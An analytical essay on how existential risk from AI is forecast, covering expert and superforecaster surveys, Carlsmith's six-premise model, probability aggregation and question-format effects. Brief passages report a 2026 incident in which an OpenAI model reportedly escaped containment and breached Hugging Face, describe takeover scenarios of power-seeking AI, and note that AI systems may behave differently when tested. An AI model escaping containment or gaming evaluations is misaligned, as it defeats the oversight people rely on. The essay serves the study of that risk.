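Most of the panel's experts and superforecasters expect a smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

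A global catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people as the smallest event that counts here, so a much smaller disaster could come first and serve as a warning. How much a warning reduces the risk depends on how people respond. Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 10% without new protections and 1% with them, and that there is a 90% chance of a warning event early enough to matter. One thinks governments would respond effectively to 90% of such warnings, which makes the overall risk 2.7%. The other thinks they would respond effectively to 20%, which makes it 8.4%, about three times as high, even though the two agree about the technology.

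The type of warning matters too. The forecasters most often expected harm from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, then from military systems. A government might respond to a blackout with better rules for power grids, which would do little about an AI system that people can't switch off. An incident in July 2026 was closer to that danger. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Someone who expects warnings to work could count this as a useful early one, but a single incident can't show how governments would respond to the next.

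### Forecasting what governments will do

LEAP also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Forecasters who expected early government action noted that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and they took this as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected later action argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government restrictions.

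On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released both, so the directive didn't count towards the forecast question, which covered only restrictions on a system's initial release. Anyone who had predicted that a major government would soon step in was right, but the question's result doesn't reflect that.

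The distinction matters because a government can order a company to cut off access to a model on the company's own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or undo harm the model has already done. A question about first releases is therefore useful for judging whether governments will act before the public is exposed, but it is a poor measure of whether they will act at all, and someone estimating existential risk needs to know both.

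International action looks harder still. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 80% of experts rated the likely coherence of AI governance in 2035 below 50 out of 100, with a median of 29. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports a UN survey in which 1,300 people from government, business, civil society and the UN ranked AI and frontier technologies 24th out of 28 global risks for how well prepared multilateral institutions are. These answers suggest widespread pessimism, but nobody can convert a score of 29 into the probability that countries would jointly enforce a ban.

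Governments may also build advanced AI themselves. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour forecasting workshop on this possibility, which produced a central forecast of 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. How the US or the EU would respond to danger in the 2040s also depends partly on who will be in charge. LEAP's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

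### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast about AI can affect the outcome, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity, whereas publishing an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth doesn't affect the asteroid's path.

Some forecasts make the outcome they predict more likely. Moore's law began as an observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. The semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for planning, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't match that pace. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts that AGI is close can similarly attract money and talented researchers, which makes rapid progress more likely.

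Other forecasts prompt people to prevent what was predicted. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. They later strengthened the agreement, and the worst damage did not occur.

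In 2009, the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated the "world avoided", in which nobody regulates ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grows by 3% a year. By 2065, the simulated world has lost 67% of its 1980 ozone. A warning of such losses looks right as a forecast of what would happen without regulation, but anyone who compared it with the real ozone layer would call it a false alarm.

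Scientists can use the simulation to tell a successful warning from a mistaken one because they understand the chemistry and can test their models against real measurements. This was much harder for the year 2000 computer bug, and there is no equivalent model for AI either. If the world reaches 2050 safely, some people will credit the warnings and others will say there was never much danger, and there may be no way to settle the argument.

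Reflexivity also makes it harder to say what an accurate forecast would be. Suppose the risk is 20% if governments ignore the danger and 2% if they act. Also suppose that the chance they act is five times the risk a trusted forecaster publishes, up to a maximum of 100%.

- If she publishes 20%, governments are certain to act and the risk is 2%.
- If she publishes 2%, there is only a 10% chance that they act and the risk is 18.2%.
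- If she publishes 10.5%, there is about a 53% chance that they act and the risk is 10.5%.

Only the last forecast is still accurate after people have read it, but publishing it leaves the risk about five times as high as publishing 20% would. A forecaster who publishes a single number therefore has to choose between being accurate and reducing the risk. She can avoid this choice by publishing two conditional forecasts, 20% if governments ignore the danger and 2% if they act, because neither becomes wrong when governments respond.

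### Why an overall estimate is a poor guide to policy

Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular course of action would change the probability. Three advisers could all put the overall risk at 20% and give a proposed licensing law a 50% chance of passing, yet disagree about the law's effect. A minister who heard only "20%" from each of them would think they agreed. One adviser thinks the law would make no difference. Another puts the risk at 5% with the law and 35% without it. The third expects the law to push AI development into less careful countries, and puts the risk at 30% with it and 10% without it.

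Forecasters have started to study the effects of policies. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes a workshop in which professional forecasters and subject experts tried to identify the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has published preliminary AI-generated forecasts for different policy scenarios. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treats their ability to answer conditional questions as an open problem.

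Conditional forecasts are harder to check, because only one of the conditions can come true. LEAP's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. At most one of those figures can be compared with a real outcome, so nobody will be able to check the $24 billion difference between them. Forecasts of what a policy would achieve have the same problem, because nobody can observe the outcome both with and without the policy.

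Even perfect conditional forecasts can mislead, because governments tend to act when they see danger. Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous by nature and an 80% chance of being mild. Restricting releases halves the risk of catastrophe either way, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it is mild. Governments can partly tell which kind of AI they face, so they restrict releases 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is mild.

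A forecaster who knew all this would correctly put the risk at 6.8% if governments restrict releases and 2% if they don't. Restrictions look harmful because governments mostly impose them when AI is dangerous, and a government that read the two figures as the effect of restrictions would reject a policy that halves the risk. To see the benefit, it would have to compare the 2.4% risk if governments always restricted releases with the 4.8% risk if they never did. Nobody could work out either of these last two figures from the forecaster's overall estimate, which would be about 3.2%.

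## Models that break the risk into steps

A forecaster with no past cases to count can still try to justify a probability with a model that a sceptic would trust. For AI, this usually means dividing the path to catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities together. The hope is that people can judge each step better than the whole path.

### Carlsmith's six premises

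The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built the best-known model of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It covers one route to existential catastrophe by 2070, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

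| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | All 15 points lower | All 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
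| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.8%** | **18%** |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for the fifth premise, for example, is the chance that humanity loses power given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. This is what makes it legitimate to multiply. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

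0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The other two columns show how sensitive the result is to the inputs. Lowering every input by 15 percentage points gives 0.8%. Raising every input by the same amount (or to 100% for the last one) gives 18%, more than twenty times as high. Few people could be confident that their 40% shouldn't have been 25% or 55%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

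In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't specify there which premises had changed. Doubling the 40% for either the third or the fifth premise would be enough. A government would want to know which had changed, because a higher probability for the third would mean that safe systems are harder to build than he had thought, while a higher probability for the fifth would mean that people are less able to recover once things go wrong.

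The best argument for having a model is that it helps locate disagreements like this. Carlsmith says he offers numbers mainly because phrases like "significant risk" make it harder to disagree productively. His view is supported by a later exercise in which Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The superforecasters' medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

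The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which together come to 42% for them and 21% for him. The last three come to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. So the two sides disagree much more about what happens after someone deploys dangerous systems than about whether such systems will be possible and tempting to build. Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, so part of that gap isn't about forecasting. But even if the superforecasters had agreed with his 95% on that premise, the product of their six estimates would only have risen from about 0.2% to 0.5%.

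The model has not brought people's totals together. Among the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

### Why a product can be too low or too high

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump won the next year. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from early scrutiny to the party convention, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances together gives about 1.6%.

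A single result can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. But the method had a flaw that was visible beforehand. A candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at later stages should go up. If Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate with a 90% chance at every stage or a weak one with a 10% chance, his chance at the first stage would be 50%, as Silver assumed. After he passed it, his chance at the second would be 82%, and his chance of passing all six, as judged at the start, would be about 27%.

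The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Someone estimating the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise has to assume that alignment turned out to be hard, companies deployed dangerous systems anyway and governments failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, people are probably worse at handling AI than they seem today. A forecaster who pictures today's world instead will give an estimate that is too low, which makes the product too low as well.

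Adding steps can also lower the estimate even when forecasters have learned nothing new. Many people are reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely. If they give 90% to each of ten steps that are actually certain, they get 35%, and with twenty steps they get 12%. Critics call these errors the multiple-stage fallacy. It may have affected the superforecasters, because their median was 1% when they estimated the whole argument directly, about five times the product of their answers for the separate steps. As with LEAP's medians, though, this mismatch isn't clear evidence of a mistake.

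Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also leaves out every route to catastrophe that skips one of them. An AI system could take control quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, without first doing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves. One reviewer's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

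The opposite error is to leave out a step that the catastrophe needs. Without the fifth premise, Carlsmith's product would be 13% instead of 5%, because every trillion-dollar disaster would count as the end of human control. A step this obvious is easier to miss in a story than in a written list. An account of how an AI system escapes, copies itself and takes over can sound likely even if it skips several points at which somebody might have stopped it. Carlsmith defends his method by arguing that people who estimate the conclusion directly may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

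Some critics object mainly to the choice of what to break into steps. The forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He thinks Carlsmith's framing biases readers towards low estimates. The AI researcher Nate Soares has a similar complaint.

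A model can list the steps needed for catastrophe or the steps needed for survival, and either approach can produce almost any answer. If a cautious person gives every step a 70% chance and catastrophe needs six steps, the risk is 12%. If survival needs six steps, such as solving alignment and getting every company to use the solution, the chance of survival is 12% and the risk is 88%. The second calculation overstates the risk if humanity could survive in some way that isn't on the list. Carlsmith rewrote his six-premise argument twice, once with only three premises and once as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, and got about 5% each time. He didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to the original version.

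Restating a risk estimate as the chance that the disaster won't happen can change how reasonable it seems. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident. This is a fair reason for Carlsmith to check his estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, and an estimate of 50% would need a justification too.

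### Uncertainty about the inputs

Carlsmith gave one number for each step, but a person who says 40% may be unsure whether the right figure is 10% or 70%. An entrant in a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, tried to account for this uncertainty by surveying 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The survey used an adapted version of Carlsmith's premises, which assumed that someone does build AGI.

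The next stage used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. For each question, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. The essay's headline estimate of the risk was 1.6%.

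Many results are low because the answers are multiplied together, so one low answer sharply reduces the product and high answers can't raise it again. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%.

The headline figure of 1.6% also depends on how the entrant averaged the 5,000 results. The entrant used a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. When most numbers are small and a few are large, this gives the small ones much more influence than an ordinary mean does. The ordinary mean of the results was 9.65%. Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying those averages, without any simulation, gives almost the same figure, 9.74%.

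A critic replied with an example in which a fair coin flip decides which of two biased coins to flip next. One biased coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, and the other has a 1% chance. Before either flip, the chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, which is the ordinary mean of the two chances. Their geometric mean is about 10%. The same calculation gives about 10% for tails, so the probabilities of heads and tails add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

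The essay used a slightly different method, the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, which gives the correct 50% only because the example is symmetrical. If the second coin's chance of heads is either 49% or 1%, the overall chance is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone who believed the 9% would refuse a bet that wins £80 on heads and loses £20 on tails, even though it makes £5 on average.

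In the essay's own results, the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds. Those worlds alone add more than 2.6 percentage points to the overall risk (7.6% of 35%), so the total can't be 1.6%.

The entrant replied that the spread mattered more than the average, and compared AI to a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If that 10% is an average of 50% for houses wired by one careless electrician and 1% for all the others, the owner should find out who wired theirs before deciding what to do. This is right because the owner's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing information.

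But the spread in the simulation comes from disagreement between 42 people, not from differences between kinds of world. The simulation combined one person's answer on alignment with another's on regaining control, as if the two were unrelated. Someone who expects alignment to fail will often expect attempts at recovery to fail too, so many of the simulated worlds match no respondent's beliefs. The headline estimate was also sensitive to a few extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when the entrant removed them. Geometric means of odds are better justified for averaging different people's forecasts, which is a separate problem.

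### The chance that the model is wrong

Changing the inputs doesn't test whether the model itself is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

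where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the real risk might be one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a million. The total is about eleven times the report's figure, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If a flaw would mean a risk of one in a hundred, the total is about a hundred times the report's figure.

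Usually nobody can accurately estimate how large the risk is if the argument is flawed. This matters less when the stated risk is tiny, because almost any plausible value will raise the total.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

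Particle physics has produced some extremely low estimates of risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10 to the power −40. The physics may well be right, but nobody can be anywhere near that confident in an argument. The estimate is derived from the theory, so it is very little help in judging the chance that the theory is mistaken.

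Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds: the background theory may be wrong, the model may apply the theory badly, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Carlsmith's calculation is simple enough for anyone to check. The doubts are about his theory that capable planning systems tend to seek power, and about whether his six premises describe how events would go.

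A small chance that the model is wrong makes little difference to an estimate as high as his 5%. If that chance is 1%, the total risk must be between 4.95% and 5.95%, however high or low the risk would be if the model were wrong. But 1% seems far too low for a model of technology that doesn't exist yet. If the chance is 50%, the total could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%, and the model hardly narrows the range.

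Allowing for flawed reasoning changes very confident estimates the most. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning of the reviewer who put the risk at 0.00002% is flawed, and the risk would be 5% if so, the total is about 0.05%, or 2,500 times his figure. The formula also changes extremely pessimistic estimates. If there is a 1% chance that Yampolskiy's 99.99% rests on a bad argument, and humanity would then have an even chance of avoiding catastrophe, the probability of avoiding it rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

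A second argument can reduce this kind of uncertainty if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But there are few independent models of AI risk. The contest entrant searched two online forums for models that give a probability for each step, and found Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that gave different numbers for the same steps.

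### Models of narrower harms

Engineers have used more elaborate versions of this approach for decades. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through its possible causes, showing whether each is enough by itself or only in combination with others. An event tree works forwards from an initial failure and branches each time a safeguard works or fails.

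These methods can avoid some of the errors described above. A fault tree can include several routes to the same disaster, and engineers can check whether parts of the system fail together. For example, two cooling pumps that each fail 1% of the time will both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. But if half of each pump's failures come from a power cut that stops both, they will fail together at least one time in 200.

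In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues propose adapting these tools to AI. They think a proper risk model needs both a scenario that sets out each step from the source of danger to the harm and an estimate of how likely and how severe the result would be. Most published work does only part of this. AI companies, for instance, measure what their models can do, but knowing that a model can write malicious code isn't enough to predict who would use it, against whom, or how much damage they would do.

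The most developed models concern cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of models that estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage done. Experts estimate how an AI system's score on tests of hacking ability would affect each of these, and a computer combines their answers into a range for the expected damage per year.

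As a simplified example, suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI brings in 20 more groups, lets each group make 15 attacks and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $54 million. The higher attack rate and the higher success rate each multiply the damage by 1.5, while the new groups multiply it by only 1.2. A company could use this breakdown to decide where safeguards would help most.

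Analysts can do this for cyberattacks because criminals have already carried out many of them, which gives the model a starting point. But the data on what AI adds are still poor. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found that test scores are mainly useful for showing that a capability exists. AI systems can soon reach the top of a test's scale, and may behave differently when they detect a test. Records of real attacks often omit whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, it will also get harder to know how much damage they would have done without it.

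This is why the modellers still have to ask experts for their inputs. Touzet and colleagues would prefer to use records of past incidents, or tests in conditions close to real use, but the records are lacking and realistic tests are rarely practical. Experts need data too, so asking them doesn't remove the problem. Some of the cyberattack models use language models to simulate experts. Touzet and colleagues still favour putting numbers on the risks because this makes scenarios easier to compare and correct, but they warn that people tend to trust a precise number more than they should.

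Silver's mistake is still common. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. A Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which factors influence which others, can represent these relationships, but someone has to supply the probabilities. If ten yes-or-no factors influence an outcome, a full table for that outcome needs 1,024 of them. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback, such as when defenders improve their security after an attack and attackers then change their methods.

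A model of existential catastrophe would need all of this, as well as steps for which there is no record, such as the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith put the probability of that step at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%. Estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers ranged from less than 1% to 95%.

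## What surveys of experts measure

Carlsmith's model and the models of cyberattacks both rely on probabilities that people have to supply. Researchers who run surveys skip the model and ask many people for the overall probability. They hope that people who build AI know something relevant, and that averaging the answers partly cancels out individual errors.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

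The best-known survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 wave. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

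To find out how much the wording mattered, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the most general version, respondents estimated how likely AI progress was to one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The means for the three extinction questions come from the paper's 2024 preprint.

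| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effects are "extremely bad", for example extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

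Of the first two questions, the one about losing control of AI has the higher median, even though losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction. This difference could be chance. Each respondent saw only one version, and the share who answered 10% or more was 47% for one version and 51% for the other. People like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of the respondents answer 10% or more.

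The answers varied widely. The middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up to 16%, more than three times the median of 5%, so people can quote either figure depending on whether they want to alarm or reassure.

As Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts, most newspaper headlines about the survey in early January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This wrongly suggests that researchers agree on the figure. It also leaves out permanent disempowerment, which respondents' estimates covered along with extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology (2025) that nobody knows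 how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

### Who answers

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many AI researchers don't worry about these risks and may not have opened the survey for that reason, and that their answers would have been lower. If so, self-selection raised the survey's estimates of risk.

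Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. By contrast, the letter for an earlier survey, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), told researchers that the results would appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* and urged them to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

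The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Worry about AI is unlikely to have made them take part, yet their median was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about these effects a lot. AI Impacts seems right to conclude that highly concerned researchers are not responsible for the overall median of 5%.

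This doesn't rule out bias from people who didn't respond because they think the subject is silly. Other differences in who replied could bias the results in either direction. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to respond, but respondents who had studied there gave a higher median for extinction, 10%, so the lower response rate probably reduced the overall result.

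About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the median for all the researchers would be below 5%. A difference of nine percentage points between the two groups is plausible, so the exact median is sensitive to who replied. But even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, a third of all the researchers would still do so, which means the finding that many AI researchers take the risk seriously would hold even with a large bias.

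Selection is much stronger in a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. These estimates cover all causes, not just AI. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans like those alive today existed.

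Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to make a career of preventing it, so we would expect a high median from this group whether or not the danger is real. People who study the subject for years may also become worried because the arguments are good. The 9% reported by Grace and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way, since worry may be a cause or a result of thinking about AI risk, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

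The audience at a public event can be even more worried about AI than specialists are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard University, attendees gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the researchers' survey. The gap may partly reflect changes to the question, since the organisers altered the wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from. They also thought it partly reflected who had chosen to come.

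### Five per cent or one in 15 million

In an experiment quoted by titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the format of a question affects the answer. It first asked 912 college graduates to answer in percentages. It then surveyed people from the same group again, this time giving them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking them to fill in the X in "1-in-X".

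| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Percentage answer is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A person who firmly believed that extinction had a 5% chance would answer "1 in 20" when asked for odds. The size of the gap suggests that most of these people had no firm number in mind. They probably thought something vaguer, such as that extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about, and used cues in the question to turn that into a figure.

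The lower answer isn't a better guide to what they believed. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 77 years, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. Other human species typically lasted around 620,000 years, so an answer this low is very hard to defend even ignoring human-made dangers. The figures for AI alone can't be checked this way.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed. It was 40% when people gave percentages and 50% when they gave odds. Perhaps people have a fairly stable sense of how dangers compare but very little sense of their absolute size. If so, a survey that asks people to rank risks would be more informative than one that asks for the probability of each.

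The graduates were not AI researchers, and Grace doubts that the effect matters much in her survey. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant something tiny. If examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest estimates, but they give somewhat higher ones.

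These points make it unlikely that the researchers' 5% is a badly rounded tiny number. But the first point assumes that respondents already have a definite belief and only have trouble writing it down, whereas the experiment suggests that the question may help create the belief. The comparison with people who had thought more is also weak evidence, because worried people think about the subject more.

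Grace and colleagues found direct evidence that wording affects the dates AI researchers predict. On average, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give them the same chance at every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so these dates should be close together. The format of the question about tasks also changed the answers. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50% chance 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away.

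### What pulls the answers up or down

One likely cause of the format effect is anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen. titotal describes an experiment in which people gave higher estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had landed on a high number. The lightning example probably lowered the graduates' answers, while asking for a percentage may raise answers, because the percentages people meet in daily life are mostly between 1 and 100. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell from this test how much each contributed.

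People who know little about a risk may also feel they have to give a moderate number. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's estimate is about 700 times too high.

Ed is an invented example, so he doesn't show how common this reasoning is. But it can't work as a general rule. Someone who gave a 5% chance to each of twenty independent disasters they knew nothing about would be committed to a 64% chance that at least one happens. The habit pushes estimates towards the middle, which makes them too high for very unlikely events and too low for very likely ones. Whether it inflates estimates of AI risk depends on the size of the risk, which is what people are trying to estimate.

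When people defer to prominent thinkers, their answers move towards whatever number is already well known. In a scenario titotal describes, a respected thinker guesses 5% in a report, a few others give similar figures because they have read it, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position. Individuals may be right to defer to people who know more, but their answers then add little new information, and the group looks more certain than it should.

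It is hard to measure how often this happens. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was fairly close to this, at 3%, but the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. If the list influenced participants, it didn't influence them all equally.

### Asking language models

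Language models are an extreme case of learning from what other people have said. In November 2026, Kauk put the general question from the researchers' survey, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at every available reasoning level. At default settings, the median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%.

The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Kauk averaged each model's five runs, which removes some random variation, but going by the study's reliability figures, single answers would still have a standard deviation of only about 6 points.

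The models' agreement should not be counted as agreement among 241 experts. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included the survey question and its published results, and companies use similar methods to shape their models' answers. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the explanations, and more of the answers may have relied on them without mentioning it. The models' 10% also lies between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, as we might expect if the models were repeating a rough average of what people have written.

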